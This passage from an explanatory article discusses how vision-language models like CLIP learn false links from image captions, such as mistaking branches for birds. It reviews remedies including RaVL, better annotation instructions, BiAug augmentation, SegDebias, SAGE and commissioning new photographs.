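gap = w × (accuracy with the feature − accuracy without it),

and adds up the gaps, ignoring minus signs. The weight w is twice the smaller number of pictures divided by the total. It is 1 if half the pictures have the feature, and close to 0 if almost all or almost none do.

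Suppose the test set has 200 photographs of squirrels, 100 on branches and 100 on lawns. The model correctly labels 50 of the squirrels on branches and 90 of those on lawns, so the accuracy gap is 0.4. It calls the other 50 squirrels on branches birds. In 40 of these 50 mistakes, the region that best matches "bird" is the branch, so the influence score is 0.8. With a weight of 1, these values would put branches high on the list.

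With only 10 squirrels on branches and 190 on lawns, the same difference in accuracy would give a gap of 0.04. The weighting keeps a few odd pictures from dominating the ranking, but it also pushes rare combinations down the list. Pictures labelled "branch" would not help, because they all contain a branch and there would be none without one for comparison. The method could connect branches with "bird" only through pictures of squirrels and other things that sit on branches.

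To measure how well RaVL works, Varma and colleagues fine-tuned models on images in which they had planted false links. Some images were COCO photographs chosen so that one thing nearly always appeared with a particular label. Others were simple pictures of digits and clothes with a red rectangle as the false clue. The researchers kept 654 cases in which a model had learned the planted link.

On average, 61.8% of RaVL's ten top-ranked regions contained the planted feature, compared with 21.2% for random ranking. None of the four earlier methods did better than random ranking, so the paper's reported 191% improvement over the closest alternative is an improvement over chance. In the 168 cases with the strongest links, RaVL reached 91.1% and the best earlier method reached 42.0%. The researchers supplied accurate boxes around the objects, so RaVL may do worse with automatically detected regions.

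They also tried it on 12 existing models without planting anything. One version of CLIP recognised fast food restaurants 79.4% of the time when the image included a shop sign with writing on it, and 31.2% when it didn't. In chest X-rays, a medical model related to CLIP detected an enlarged heart in 35.3% of the cases where metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible and 20.0% of those where they weren't. The clips are irrelevant, but a sign is a reasonable clue to a restaurant, so a person still has to decide which links are mistakes.

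### Retraining against the link

The second half of RaVL retrains the model to ignore the feature it has found. In the butterfly example, the program marks the flower regions in the training pictures and searches the captions for the word "butterfly". It then trains the model with

loss = λ × contrastive loss + (1 − λ) × region loss,

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. The region loss falls when "butterfly" scores highly with the regions that aren't flowers, and rises when it scores highly with the flowers.

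The table shows average results for the 106 real-photograph cases in which RaVL found the planted link most reliably. The worst group is the kind of picture on which a model is least accurate, such as pictures of butterflies without flowers.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuning with upsampling | 66.7% | 37.7% |
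| RaVL | 70.2% | 40.8% |

Upsampling, which usually means showing a model the underrepresented examples more often, accounts for 6.7 of the 9.8 points that RaVL gained on the worst group. The 8.2% improvement that Varma and colleagues report is relative to upsampling and amounts to the other 3.1 points. These averages cover only cases in which the first half of the method had largely succeeded, so someone who applied RaVL to a model with unknown faults should expect a smaller gain.

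Upsampling can only repeat pictures that a collection already has. Training on regions might partly make up for missing pictures, because a photograph of a bird on a branch usually has a region that shows only the branch. If the region loss lowered the score between that region and "bird", the model would get some of the training that pictures of bare branches would have provided. No known study has tested this with birds.

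### Four sets of instructions for the same pictures

Missing information in captions can be remedied more simply, by asking annotators to include it. Kamath and colleagues tested this by having annotators caption 100 COCO photographs under one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing collections (COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, which is part of Molmo's training data). The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for positions, counts, absences and events before or after the picture.

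Annotators had to write at least eight words per caption but could write as much as they needed. They earned $15 for each hour of estimated work. Those who took longer received a bonus, but they didn't know about it in advance, so they still had a reason to be brief. The researchers then checked by hand how many captions contained each kind of information.

| Captions that contained | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | The researchers' own |
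|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Counting | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |

The photographs were the same each time, so they can't explain the differences in the results. With only 100 captions for each set of instructions, the difference between 8% and 14% for position could be chance, but the increases from 2% to 52% and from 2% to 44% are too large to be chance. These increases also show that absences and events are not especially hard to put into words.

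Instructions to annotators added only the kinds of information they asked for. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions asked for counts and positions, and neither increased mentions of time much. When annotators had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, position appeared in 10 of 50 captions and counting in 25, about double the earlier rates, but the rarest kinds, negation and time, still didn't appear.

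Better instructions can't make up for missing pictures, though. Most of the counts annotators gave were "two", and the researchers found that few of the photographs showed more than two of anything. Similarly, annotators won't write "a bare branch" if no photograph shows one, whatever their instructions.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether this much extra information would improve a model. They couldn't afford to collect a large new set of captions, so they simulated one for counting. Under their instructions, 39% of captions had included counting. To reach the same share, they mixed 9,000 examples from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions, with 17,138 of LLaVA-1.5's own training examples. They then fine-tuned the larger LLaVA-1.5 model on the mixture.

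The model's score on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary examples, about 7% of which involved counting, raised it only to 50.7%. The difference of 3.7 points, about 19 of the 507 test pictures, is encouraging but not large. The larger gain also came from questions written to teach counting, and ordinary captions that happen to mention a number may help less. The experiment did not include negation.

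### When a model writes the captions

Paying people to write millions of captions is expensive, so developers increasingly use models instead. These models learned mostly from human writing, and Kamath and colleagues note that they omit the same details people do unless asked to include them. Asking isn't always enough. LLaVA-1.5's developers asked GPT-4 for objects' positions, and it often got them wrong.

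A captioning model can also add its own mistakes to the training data. If it reports a bird in 200 of 1,000 pictures of empty branches, a new model trained on those captions will have 200 examples in which the word "bird" goes with an empty branch. Most of the other 800 captions may describe the light or the season without saying that the branch is empty.

Kamath and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because models need better captions to improve, but have to improve before they can write better captions. To get around this, people could check the captions for a sample of images of bare branches before any of the captions are used for training. Asking a second model to check is cheaper, but it works only if that model doesn't make the same mistake.

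### Making the missing pictures

Researchers can edit the pictures they have instead of finding or taking new ones. Qu and Xie did this with the pasted objects from their ImageNet-Paste test. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs while a program kept pasting in small pictures of other things, some of which rarely share a caption with the photograph's main object. On new pictures edited in the same way, the accuracy gap between common and rare pairs fell from 10 points to 1.

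On GenPairs, where an image generator drew both things as one scene, the training made almost no difference. The link between PMI and accuracy was about as strong as in a model fine-tuned on unedited photographs. Qu and Xie suggest that the two tests measure different weaknesses. Another possibility is that the model learned to ignore small pasted rectangles, which would help a lot on ImageNet-Paste but not at all on a generated scene of a muffin resting on a rifle. Either way, a remedy can seem to have nearly solved the problem if researchers test the model only on the kind of picture used to train it.

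An earlier method produced more natural edits and wrote new captions to go with them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets*, called it BiAug. It starts from a captioned photograph:

1. ChatGPT reads the caption and lists up to five things that are probably visible, including things that the caption doesn't name.
2. An object detector looks for each one in the photograph, and the program discards any that it can't find.
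3. ChatGPT writes two contrasting descriptions of the same object, such as "a blue boat" and "a red boat", and adds each one to the caption.
4. An image generator repaints the object to match each description.

BiAug produced about 922,000 new examples from about 288,000 captioned photographs. The researchers removed those in which the detector was less than 90% confident, which left 586,000. They then fine-tuned one copy of CLIP on the old and new pictures together, and another on the old pictures alone for the same number of steps. The first copy did better on all four parts of a test in which a model must choose between a correct caption and a scrambled one. It was also slightly better at ordinary searches on COCO, where it ranked the right picture first for 35.6% of captions, compared with 34.6% for the other copy.

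The quality of the generated pictures mattered a great deal. Without the confidence filter, the copy trained on them did worse than the copy trained on no new pictures. Wu and colleagues also list cost as a limitation. Language models and image generators have improved since 2023, so the errors that made the filter necessary may now be less common.

BiAug changes the properties of objects but doesn't remove them, so it never turned a perched bird into an empty branch. Its first two steps would still be useful for pictures of birds. Given the caption "robin", ChatGPT might suggest a branch and the detector could confirm it, which would add the word "branch" that the photographer left out. The last step could replace the bird with background, but an image generator trained on web pictures might fill the hole with leaves or another bird.

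### Confusing examples and balanced batches

BiAug's red and blue boats are *hard negatives*, meaning wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. In the earlier two-pair example, training barely penalized a matching model for confusing birds with branches, because the other caption in the batch was "a red car". Adding a picture of the same branch with a bird on it, and a caption for each picture, makes the penalty much larger.

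Lo's formula suggests that the incentive could grow about a thousandfold. If one wrong caption in ten is a deliberate swap, the most a bag-of-words model can lose rises from the earlier 0.00007 to about 0.07.

Both captions need a matching picture. If "a bare branch" were always the wrong answer, a model could learn to reject that phrase without looking at the branch. BiAug's pairs avoid this because each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other. When Wu and colleagues left out the hard negatives, accuracy fell on the two parts of the test that scramble word order. This is some evidence for the method, but it concerns word order rather than missing objects. Researchers must also know which things a model is likely to confuse before they can write hard negatives for them.

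*Concept-Aware Batch Sampling* instead uses its object labels to choose which pairs go into each batch. A developer could use such labels to include rare things in batches more often. In the earlier example, the 400 million pairs, 400 of which show bare branches, would fill about 12,200 batches of CLIP's size. Putting one of those 400 pairs in every batch would show the model each picture about 30 times in a single pass through the data, and the model might begin to memorise them.

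Balancing the counts of individual things isn't enough, because a batch could contain equal numbers of birds and branches with every bird on a branch. The program would have to select pictures that have a branch and no bird, which depends on the detector having detected every bird. The detector's labels are also most likely to miss extremely rare things.

### Correcting the answer afterwards

Retraining is impractical for someone who only uses a model, so some researchers adjust the picture or the label texts when the model is run. Wu and Cai's SegDebias adjusts the picture, after the user names what matters in it, such as a bird. A detector finds the bird and a second program traces its outline. SegDebias then makes small changes to everything outside the outline until the background scores almost equally with every possible label. Finally, it puts the original bird back and has CLIP classify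 the result. The changes take less than a tenth of a second per picture on average.

The researchers tested it on Waterbirds with three versions of CLIP. The worst group here is the combination of bird and background that CLIP recognises least well.

| CLIP version | Worst group, before and after | All pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 45.3% → 71.6% | 84.4% → 88.2% |
| Smaller, with fine patches | 25.8% → 36.4% | 79.8% → 74.8% |
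| Smaller, with coarse patches | 41.5% → 50.2% | 69.1% → 61.1% |

The large version improved on both measures. Blanking out the background alone raised its worst-group accuracy to only 56.5%, so the adjustment does more than hide the background. The two smaller versions became less accurate overall, perhaps because familiar backgrounds had often helped them.

Wu and Cai say that SegDebias needs no knowledge of a dataset's biases, and it is true that nobody has to list the misleading backgrounds. But someone has to name the target object, and every picture in Waterbirds contains a bird. In a picture of a bare branch, the detector would have no bird to outline. If it correctly found none, CLIP would not be needed to decide whether a bird was present. If it outlined a twig by mistake, SegDebias would preserve the twig and neutralise everything else.

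*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes the wording of the labels without changing the picture. CLIP's answers depend partly on this wording, such as whether a label reads "a photo of a landbird" or "a picture of a landbird". For each picture, the method tries a range of wordings and measures the difference between the highest and lowest label scores. It keeps the wordings with the largest differences and averages their scores. The reasoning is that a misleading background raises the wrong label's score, which leaves the right and wrong labels with similar scores.

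Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 36.7% to 44.9% on average across five models. One version of CLIP gained 18.5 points, another gained 0.3, and a model called ALIGN lost 3.0.

SAGE can fail when a false link is strong enough to put the wrong label far ahead. Suppose that, for an image of a bare branch, one wording scores 0.30 for "bird" and 0.22 for "branch", while another scores 0.25 and 0.27. SAGE would choose the first wording because its scores differ more, and would answer "bird", although the second wording gives the right answer. SAGE requires less advance knowledge than SegDebias, just a list of labels and some wordings, but it can only choose among scores that the model already produces.

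### Commissioning pictures of bare branches

The most direct way to reduce the confusion between birds and branches is to take the missing photographs. The fixed camera suggested earlier as a test could also supply training pictures. The collection should also include birds on fences and water, and branches with squirrels, snow or blossom, so that neither always appears with the other.

The new pictures could easily create a new shortcut. If all the branches without birds were photographed in winter and all the perched birds in spring, a model could learn to treat leaves as a sign of a bird. The photographers should therefore take both kinds of picture in every season, with the same cameras and at the same distances. They should also set aside test pictures from places the model has never seen, since Qu and Xie's results show that little can be learned from testing a model on pictures like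 those it was trained on.

Annotators would need explicit instructions, because hardly anyone mentions a branch unprompted. They could be asked to name the largest thing in the picture and say what it is attached to and whether anything is on it. That should produce captions such as "a bare oak branch" and "a robin on a bare oak branch". For a question-answering model, they could add "Is there a bird in this picture?", with "no" as the right answer about half the time.

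At $15 an hour, a caption that takes one minute to write costs 25 cents, so 10,000 captions would cost $2,500, not counting the photography. That is affordable for one pair of things, but the words in LAION-400M's captions form about 236 million pairs, and spending $2,500 on each would cost roughly $590 billion. If only one pair in 10,000 needed the work, it would still cost $59 million. Developers therefore have to choose which confusions to fix, and they have little reason to begin with one that no customer has complained about.

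There is no known plan to pay for photographs of bare branches. The makers of a bird identification app have the clearest motive, because their users will point the app at trees. Conservation groups that count birds from photographs might also contribute. They may already have suitable pictures, because automatic wildlife cameras often go off when the wind moves a branch, though the cameras' owners usually throw the empty pictures away.
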